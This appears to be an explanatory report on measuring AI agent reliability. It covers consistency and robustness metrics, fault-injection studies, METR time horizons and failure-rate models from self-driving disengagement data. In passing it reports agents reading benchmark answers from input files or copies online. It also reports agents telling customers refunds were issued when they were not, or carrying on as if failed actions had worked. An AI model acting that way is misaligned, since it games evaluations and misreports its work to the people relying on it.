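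Outcome consistency is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of its results (1 for success, 0 for failure) is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. The score divides the variance by this maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.6² = 0.36. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

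Testers don't know p, so they use the share of successes they observe. With only five runs, this makes erratic agents look steadier than they are, because five successes in a row sometimes happen by chance. The erratic agent above would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. A separate mistake in an early preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed it, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it in the published version.

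### Twelve measures of an agent's behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures in four groups. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
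| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by their mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
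| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Only the Brier score counts towards predictability, so an agent that states 90% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare but severe harm.

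### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings and pays refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they kept only the other 26.

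The researchers ran each agent five times on every task and switched off random word choice where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding, which can change with server load. An agent that uses random word choice in practice may be less consistent than these results suggest.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months of releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists each agent's scores across both benchmarks.

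| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to injected faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded prompts | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |

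Agents tended to use the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Judging by the resource scores, the cost, time or number of calls for the same task typically varied by 20% to 40% of its average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Newer models stated confidence levels that were closer to their actual accuracy, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

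Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the researchers injected faults, but only two did when the researchers reworded the prompts.

The slow rise in overall reliability is hard to interpret, because that score has less room to improve than accuracy does. A weak agent can still have robustness ratios near 1, and an agent that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75 regardless of its accuracy. Nine of the 15 agents had Brier scores below 0.75, so their stated confidence was less useful than a constant 50%.

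Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of it. An agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time can't score below 0.44, while one that succeeds half the time can score 0. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it failed the same tasks repeatedly.

Flaws in the test software can raise the score in the same way. While preparing the final results, the researchers found that agents could read some GAIA answers in an input file or look them up on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Any of these problems could have made an agent look more consistent, and the researchers fixed them.

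The newest of the 15 models is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the study covers none of the leading models of late 2026. According to the dashboard, which still listed 15 agents in late November, the researchers had not yet been able to test Claude Opus 4.8.

### How many injected faults reached the agents?

The high scores for fault robustness are weaker evidence than they appear. The test software selects 20% of tool and API calls for a fault. In the published pseudocode, it then retries each of these calls itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in

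0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, the agent has a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault.

Most of these faults are also easy to notice, because 90% are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors. The other 10% are truncated, malformed or empty replies, so these reach the agent in only about one call in 500. The results therefore show that agents cope with occasional error messages, but reveal little about how they handle bad data.

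The comparison with rewording is uneven for the same reason, since every run in the rewording test had a changed prompt. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, adding typos and abbreviations. The procedure discarded very short versions but did not separately check that the others kept every detail, so an agent may sometimes have failed because the prompt had lost information.

### Faults in the model's replies

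*AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead injects faults between the agent software and the language model it calls. It intercepts the model's replies on the network and replaces them with errors, cuts them short, empties them or garbles them. This approach is called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark that injects tool faults, traces it to Netflix, whose engineers deliberately caused failures in running systems.

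The 65 fault settings in AgentChaos include single faults and faults in every call, in 30% of calls or in the first three calls. According to the project's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the evaluation leaves out any task in which the fault never occurred, so the results describe what happens once a fault has reached the agent software.

The table shows how many percentage points each system lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, averaged over the fault settings.

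| System | How it works | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Planner, coder and debugger in sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Agents debate the answer | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | A coder works with an agent that runs the code | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Several agents revise the work repeatedly | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

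Tan and colleagues conclude that the structure of the software determines robustness and the model does not. They also state that the systems rank the same with all four models, but their figures contradict this. MapCoder ranks last with every model, but the order of the other three systems changes. MAD, for example, lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. Among these three, switching models changed the loss by five or six points, about as much as switching systems did.

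A plausible cause of MapCoder's weakness is that it passes work through a linear sequence of steps, so a truncated plan damages every later step. A system that runs and revises its code may detect that something is missing. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that designs with such feedback neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse.

A fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points. But Tan and colleagues tested it on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so the tasks may explain the small loss. They also rebuilt all five systems on one software framework, and the original versions may handle errors differently.

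Truncated replies did the most harm. Agent software usually retries after an error message, but a reply that stops early can look complete, so the next step uses it. Existing diagnostic methods identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases, according to the AgentChaos documentation. An engineer investigating such a failure could easily blame the model for a network fault.

### Checking what the agent leaves behind

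For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the databases. The researchers injected no faults.

An attempt succeeds only if the databases end up in the right state, with no missing or extra changes. An agent fails if it tells a customer "your refund is on its way" without issuing the refund, or if it issues the refund but also alters another customer's order. Thirty tasks also include checks on the agent's final message.

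Rabanser and colleagues didn't test three of the models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. The last column below shows estimates of outcome consistency based on the published results.

| Model | Average success | Solved in all 20 attempts | Estimated outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.85 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.49 |

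The estimate uses the fact that the average of (2p − 1)² equals

4 × [variance of p across tasks + (average success − 0.5)²].

For Claude Opus 5, the published standard error of 1.91 points over 507 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 43 points in success rates across tasks. The formula then gives 4 × (0.43² + 0.165²) = 0.85.

Opus 5 therefore resembles the steady agent in the opening example. If it had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, it would solve only 0.03% of them in all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the erratic agent because it solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but few of them every time. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, which is played by another language model and can word its replies differently on each attempt.

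Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by their most visible symptom. On average, agents mishandled a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup in 79.9% of them, and some agents carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10.3%, agents changed a record but left it in the wrong state. These symptoms don't prove what caused each failure.

Tool problems made up an even higher share of failures for the strongest models, at 96.4% for Opus 5, but these models failed less often. Tool problems were the main issue in about 32% of all attempts by Opus 5 and about 63% of those by Mistral-Large-3, the weakest model.

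### Why the studies disagree about faults

Agents tolerate nearly all tool faults in one study but fail mostly because of tool errors in another. The kind of error explains much of the difference. A timeout usually goes away when the agent repeats the call. But if a booking system rejects a change because the customer hasn't confirmed it, the same call will fail again, and the agent has to work out what is missing.

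Agents also cope better with faults they can see. *AgentCheck* (2026) compared two kinds of tool fault on the same five agent configurations, with ten tests for each fault. The agents passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data. *ChaosLLM* (2026) reports that agents coped with obvious tool failures, while plausible but slightly wrong outputs misled them. The damage from truncated replies in AgentChaos fits this pattern. A study that injects mainly error messages will therefore make agents look more robust than one that injects false data.

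The studies also measure the accuracy lost to faults differently. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy with faults by normal accuracy, while Tan and colleagues report the difference between the two. A fall from 80% to 70% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both losses of ten percentage points, but the ratios are 0.88 and 0.5.

None of these experiments measures how often such faults occur in normal use. If one model reply in 10,000 were truncated and a task needed 20 replies, about 0.2% of tasks would contain a truncated reply. Even if all of those tasks failed, they would be far fewer than the third of attempts that Opus 5 failed without any injected fault. For a service with good network connections, repeated runs may therefore reveal more failures than fault injection does.

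### Is a separate reliability score worthwhile?

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability will continue to need measuring separately from accuracy, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks on which agents fall short of perfect accuracy. Agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4's average accuracy of 65.4% was not statistically different from Opus 5's 66.5%, but its outcome consistency was 0.63 by the same estimate, compared with 0.85 for Opus 5.

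Accuracy can fall from one model to the next while consistency rises. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, averaged only 58.3% on Thinkingbox, but its estimated consistency was 0.86. A company that replaced GPT-5.4 with it would get more failures, but they would be easier to predict. These figures suggest that consistency can improve substantially between models, although Rabanser and colleagues mostly did not find such improvement in the earlier models they tested.

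Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers can leave out some consistency measures where variety is useful. This works best for measures of how an agent reaches its result. A research assistant that searches in a different order each time may find more sources, and its user loses nothing if the answer is right every time. However, an auditor who has to follow each step would want the order to stay the same. Outcome consistency is harder to leave out, because even a brainstorming tool, whose ideas should differ between runs, should produce usable ones every time.

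The choice of weights in the overall score is a more serious problem. Rabanser and colleagues call it subjective and advise readers to look at the individual measures. For example, one of the 15 agents on their dashboard has the highest robustness, at 0.99, but the lowest outcome consistency, at 0.55. It completes only 50.3% of its tasks and ranks seventh with equal weights, but a developer who cared only about robustness would rank it first.

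A company choosing an agent can set a minimum for each measure that matters to it instead of weighting the measures, so that a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on another. Rabanser and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. A programmer who reviews every change can work with an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten, but a company whose agent pays refunds unattended would need high minimums for accuracy, outcome consistency and compliance.

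## Does an AI agent become more likely to fail as a task gets longer?

An AI agent that completes most tasks that take a person five minutes may complete very few that take a week. A plot of its success rate against task length looks like the reliability function R(t), with task length in place of running time. But R(t) describes the same kind of unit as it ages, while each point on the agent's curve comes from a different set of tasks. The curve can therefore fall even if the agent is no more likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task than in the first.

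### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, where Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. An agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results on a logarithmic scale of human time t, which amounts to

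S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

S is the probability of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply S falls as tasks get longer. Setting S to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

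*tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. By March 2026, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate and advises against taking it literally. METR had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of them were estimated rather than measured. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

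METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses this shortage. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the curve. If a task consists of many steps and each could end the attempt, a task twice as long has twice as many chances to fail. With a constant failure rate λ per minute of human time, success declines exponentially:

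S(t) = exp(−λt) = (1/2)^(t/h).

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Solving for the task length at which success equals p gives

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of h | With a half-life of ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 95% | 0.074 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 8.7 minutes |
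| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

A company that needs 99% reliability could therefore give this agent only tasks shorter than nine minutes. Under the model, the 50% horizon has to double about six times before the 99% horizon is as long as the 50% horizon is now. That would take three and a half years at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured, or two years at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports.

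Nobody has tested the lower rows of the table directly. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Does the curve fit the model?

The 80% horizon is easier to check. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.32. GPT-5's ratio was 0.18. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR figures from March 2026 that put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

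Part of this disagreement may come from how the curves were fitted. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Such penalties tend to flatten a fitted curve, so the earlier ratios may be too low.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curves from METR's records of individual runs. The ratio was a quarter or less for 19 of 20 models on the current set of tasks, but for only 17 of 32 on the original set. A single constant failure rate therefore fits the current tasks poorly.

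Other analysts have fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), which allows the failure rate to change. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted in 2026 that agents' failure rate probably declines during a task rather than staying constant.

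For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means more failures on short tasks than a constant rate would. The table compares four curves that all pass through 50% at ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve, with a ratio of 0.2 | 2 hours | 2.9 minutes |

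An agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, isn't enough to calculate its 99% horizon reliably, because curves with the same 50% horizon give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 17.

### Three explanations of the same curve

A curve of success against task length can't show how the failure rate changes while an agent works, because at least three things affect its shape:

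- **Accumulating errors.** An agent may fail more often late in a task because its own earlier mistakes mislead it.
- **Harder long tasks.** A long task may be harder from its first step, for example because it comes with a larger program to read.
- **Differences between tasks.** Among tasks of the same length, some may suit the agent much better than others.

Differences between tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per minute and the other half 0.01. The combined curve implies a rate of 0.055 for the shortest tasks, 0.016 at 30 minutes and 0.010 at an hour. The rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes at an hour come from the easier half. Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with κ below 1 could come from tasks whose failure rates are constant or rising. In one simulation with constant rates, the fitted κ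 was 0.53.

Tasks do differ this much in METR's data. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that when a model repeated a task, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. About 60% would have been expected if the runs were independent.

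### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice can account for these differences. If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, its chance of succeeding at that task twice equals its chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long, since exp(−λt)² = exp(−2λt). This stays true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the agent is then more likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task than once at a two-hour task, its failure rate must be rising during the task.

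Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the median of 20 models, two successes on a one-hour task were as likely as one success on a task of about 95 minutes, which points to a rising failure rate. Of the ten models with the longest horizons, nine had confidence intervals that excluded a constant rate. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models' intervals excluded a constant rate. No version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling rate.

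Even the stronger result could mean either that the failure rate rises during a task or that longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao proves that researchers can't distinguish these explanations using only data on final outcomes, except in special cases, such as when longer tasks have higher success rates. Otherwise, they also have to look at what happens partway through.

### The same steps in a longer task

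Zhao therefore tested models on chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous number by one given number and added another. For example, multiplying 3 by 2 and adding 1 gives 7. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length.

The same steps were harder in longer tasks. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right in the short version, but only 573 of 800 did in the long one, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. Further experiments on new chains found differences of 9.5 to 14 points. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the difference between 48 and 96 steps was 31.5 points.

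The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, which is very little for a current model.

The failure rate also rose within runs. If every step were equally likely to fail, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance for the first 24. In the first experiment, the share of fully correct runs was 49.5 percentage points below that prediction. Mistakes in earlier answers can't explain the shortfall, because Zhao counted each run as failed from its first wrong number. Confusion in the model's reasoning before it answered may still have contributed.

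When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th number and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model made about as few mistakes as on the first 24 steps of a short task. A developer might get the same benefit by splitting a long job into parts, but would need a way to check each part's result. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the shorter lists or the fresh start.

The two models tested were small and did only arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents using tools. The method would also work for agents. A benchmark could include short and long versions of a task with the same beginning, and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

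### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Researchers can isolate the effect of earlier errors by comparing the same late step after a correct history and after one that contains mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* summarises experiments by Sinha and colleagues that gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at turn 100.

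Qwen3-8B also used reasoning in Zhao's experiments, and its failure rate still rose. A model that resists the influence of its own past mistakes can therefore still fail more often as a task goes on, because a longer input can also raise the failure rate.

Agents can also repair their mistakes, which an analysis that stops at the first error doesn't count. METR scores the final result, so an agent that breaks a file and then restores it can still succeed. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can turn correct answers into wrong ones, and recommends counting changes in both directions.

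### When a chatbot gives up a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied failure over the course of a conversation. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept only the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then sent up to eight follow-up messages meant to make the model change its answer, for example by appealing to an expert or claiming that everyone disagreed. They counted a conversation as failed at the first wrong answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

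In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 failed within eight rounds, at round 5.7 on average. A constant risk of about 12% per round would produce the same number of failures, but at round 3.9 on average, so the risk rose as these conversations went on. Differences between conversations can't explain the rise, because those more prone to failure tend to fail earlier, which lowers the average risk among the rest. However, the follow-up messages varied in kind, so some of the rise could come from more persuasive messages arriving later.

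Sudden changes of subject or wording between messages were the strongest warning sign of failure, multiplying GPT-4o's risk by about 4.7 in one statistical model. Li, Krishnan and Padman also conclude that gradual change accumulated over a conversation protects a model from failure. Their results conflict on this point, because the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change survived for a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 or more. Accumulated change also grows with every round a conversation survives, so it may be a result of survival rather than a cause.

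The statistical model was still useful as an alarm. It gave a warning before the wrong answer in 76% of the failing conversations, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the others.

### Human time as a clock

Human working time is an imperfect measure of task length for an AI agent because people and agents find different things difficult. An agent may write a program in one attempt that would take a person all afternoon, then get stuck on a dialog box that the person would close in a second. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The risk added by an extra minute of human time may therefore vary with task length, contrary to the assumption of a constant failure rate per human minute.

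The human times are uncertain. METR's testers were new to each task, and someone familiar with the project would often be faster. METR also averages the times of successful attempts only. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that including the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

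A task's measured length also depends on what counts as one task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. That makes sense as a measure of difficulty, but it doesn't capture the risk to a customer who needs all 1,000 answers to be right. Even an agent that solves each problem with 99.9% reliability would have only about a 37% chance of getting them all right, if its mistakes are independent.

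Horizons on real work may be far shorter than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of the 80% horizon with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general capability score, so they aren't METR measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Operators who want the failure rate for a particular job will have to measure it on that job.

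## How is a failure rate estimated from operating records?

An operator can estimate how often a system fails on its own work from the logs of that work. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define what counts as a failure before looking at the records.
2. Record the exposure in a unit that suits the system. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest miles for a self-driving car and the number of calls for an algorithm.
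3. Choose a statistical model that suits the record. Pass/fail tests give a proportion, while a system that fails, returns to service and fails again gives a series of dated events.
4. Check the model's assumptions, for example that one failure doesn't make another more likely.
5. State the rate with its uncertainty, and name the conditions and software version it applies to.

Hong, Lian and colleagues organise similar work under the acronym SMART: structure of the system, metrics, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning. Their analysis of causes separates how often a disturbance arrives from how likely the system is to fail when it does:

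failure rate = sum over disturbances of (arrival rate × probability of failure).

Suppose a delivery robot meets glare twice per 100 hours and fails in 10% of those cases. It also meets blocked pavements five times per 100 hours and fails in 1% of those cases. Its failure rate is then 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 per 100 hours. Moving it to a sunnier city would make it meet glare more often, while better training would lower the probability that it fails in such cases.

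Checking whether failures are independent can change the estimate. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of reliability data that includes errors from a simulated car. Two of the car's modules detect objects and a third uses their output to locate the objects, so a detection error can trigger a location error. A model that allowed for this triggering predicted errors more accurately than models that treated each module separately.

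### Models for a changing rate

If the rate is constant, the estimate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. But developers repair faults, so the rate often changes. Analysts then commonly use a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which failures occur independently of each other at a rate λ(t) that varies over time. The expected number of failures between times s and t is

Λ(s, t) = ∫ₛᵗ λ(u) du,

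and the probability of having none in that period is exp(−Λ(s, t)).

Each reliability-growth model assumes a particular shape for this rate, and the table shows three common shapes. The analyst fits the values a, b and c to the data, and their meanings differ from row to row.

| Model | Expected failures by time t | Total in the long run | Assumption about repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | a[1 − exp(−bt^c)] | a | The supply of failures is finite, and repairs use it up |
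| Gompertz | a[c^(b^t) − c] | a(1 − c) | The supply is also finite, but the rate may rise before it falls |
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/a) ln(1 + abt) | No limit | Each repair lowers the rate by the same percentage |

The Weibull model here counts repeated failures, unlike the Weibull curve for a single agent run, which ends at the first failure.

The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that the failure rate falls exponentially with the expected number of failures so far. Differentiating its formula for the expected number of failures gives a rate of b/(1 + abt), which equals b × exp(−a × expected failures so far). If a is 0.05, each failure and its repair lower the rate by about 5%, and 14 of them halve it. The rate never reaches zero, and improvement slows because failures, and therefore repairs, become rarer.

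Hong, Lian and colleagues doubt that the usual assumption of steady repair suits AI, because a trained model may contain errors that nobody can remove and depends more on its surroundings than ordinary software does. They point to a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds a constant failure rate to a falling one, so repairs can lower the total rate only to a fixed minimum.

### 479 disengagements in California

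The best-studied public record of this kind comes from tests of self-driving cars in California. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode and the test driver takes over. From December 2017, companies had to report the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021; journal version Min and colleagues, 2022) analysed disengagements over the two years to November 2019 for four companies that tested extensively.

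| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, so a ranking by raw counts would put it last instead of first.

Hong, Min and colleagues multiplied a baseline rate per 1,000 miles by each vehicle's daily mileage, which they estimated from monthly totals. They fitted the three growth models and compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for models that fit the data closely with few parameters. The Gompertz model had the lowest AIC for Waymo and Cruise, the Weibull model for Pony AI, and the Musa–Okumoto model for Zoox, where it reduced to a constant rate of about 0.6 per 1,000 miles.

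They concluded that the other three companies had improved. By the end, the disengagement rate per 1,000 miles had fallen from about 0.1 to about 0.05 at Waymo, from about 0.2 to about 0.05 at Cruise, and from 10 to about 0.1 at Pony AI. They found no sign that some vehicles in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others.

Pony AI's high starting rate is based on very little driving. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove about ten miles a day.

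The Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto models fit Waymo's disengagement data almost equally well, with AICs of 2769.70 and 2769.78, but their predictions are very different. For a vehicle driving a steady 1,000 miles a day, the fitted Gompertz curve predicts about 60 disengagements in the first two years and only 26 more after that, however long the vehicle keeps driving. The Musa–Okumoto curve has no upper limit on total disengagements. A good fit to past records is therefore a weak reason to trust a growth model's forecast.

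In the Gompertz model fitted to Waymo's data, the rate rises from 0.076 per 1,000 miles at the start to 0.094 after eight months, then falls to 0.056 by the end. A more flexible curve, which Hong, Min and colleagues built from smoothly joined pieces, had a much better AIC of 2756.21, so Waymo's rate probably varied in ways that none of the three growth models could fit.

### Did Waymo's cars improve?

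Pan and colleagues, who include Hong, reanalysed the same files in 2026 with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements by month and assumed that

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where t is the month. The rate then changes by the same percentage every month, and a negative β means improvement.

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its monthly counts should typically differ from the expected number by about three. If they differ by more, the usual standard errors are too small and trends look more certain than they are. Pan and colleagues measured this extra variation with a ratio, φ, which is about 1 when the Poisson assumption holds, and multiplied each standard error by √φ. The last column below shows the resulting 95% confidence intervals.

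| Company | Monthly change in rate | φ | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Before the correction, Waymo's β was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011. This was weak evidence of improvement, because β was 1.9 standard errors below zero and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. The correction raised the standard error to 0.016, which left β only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The trends at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear, at 6 and 3.5 standard errors from zero.

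The interval for the change in the rate between the first month and the last runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise, so Waymo may still have improved. The rate may also have risen and then fallen, as the Gompertz curve suggests. A constant monthly change would then fit badly, and the poor fit would itself increase φ. Pan and colleagues mention other possible causes of the extra variation, including changes in the fleet and its routes. They recommend that someone in Waymo's position keep monitoring rather than report progress.

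### Why a disengagement is a poor measure of danger

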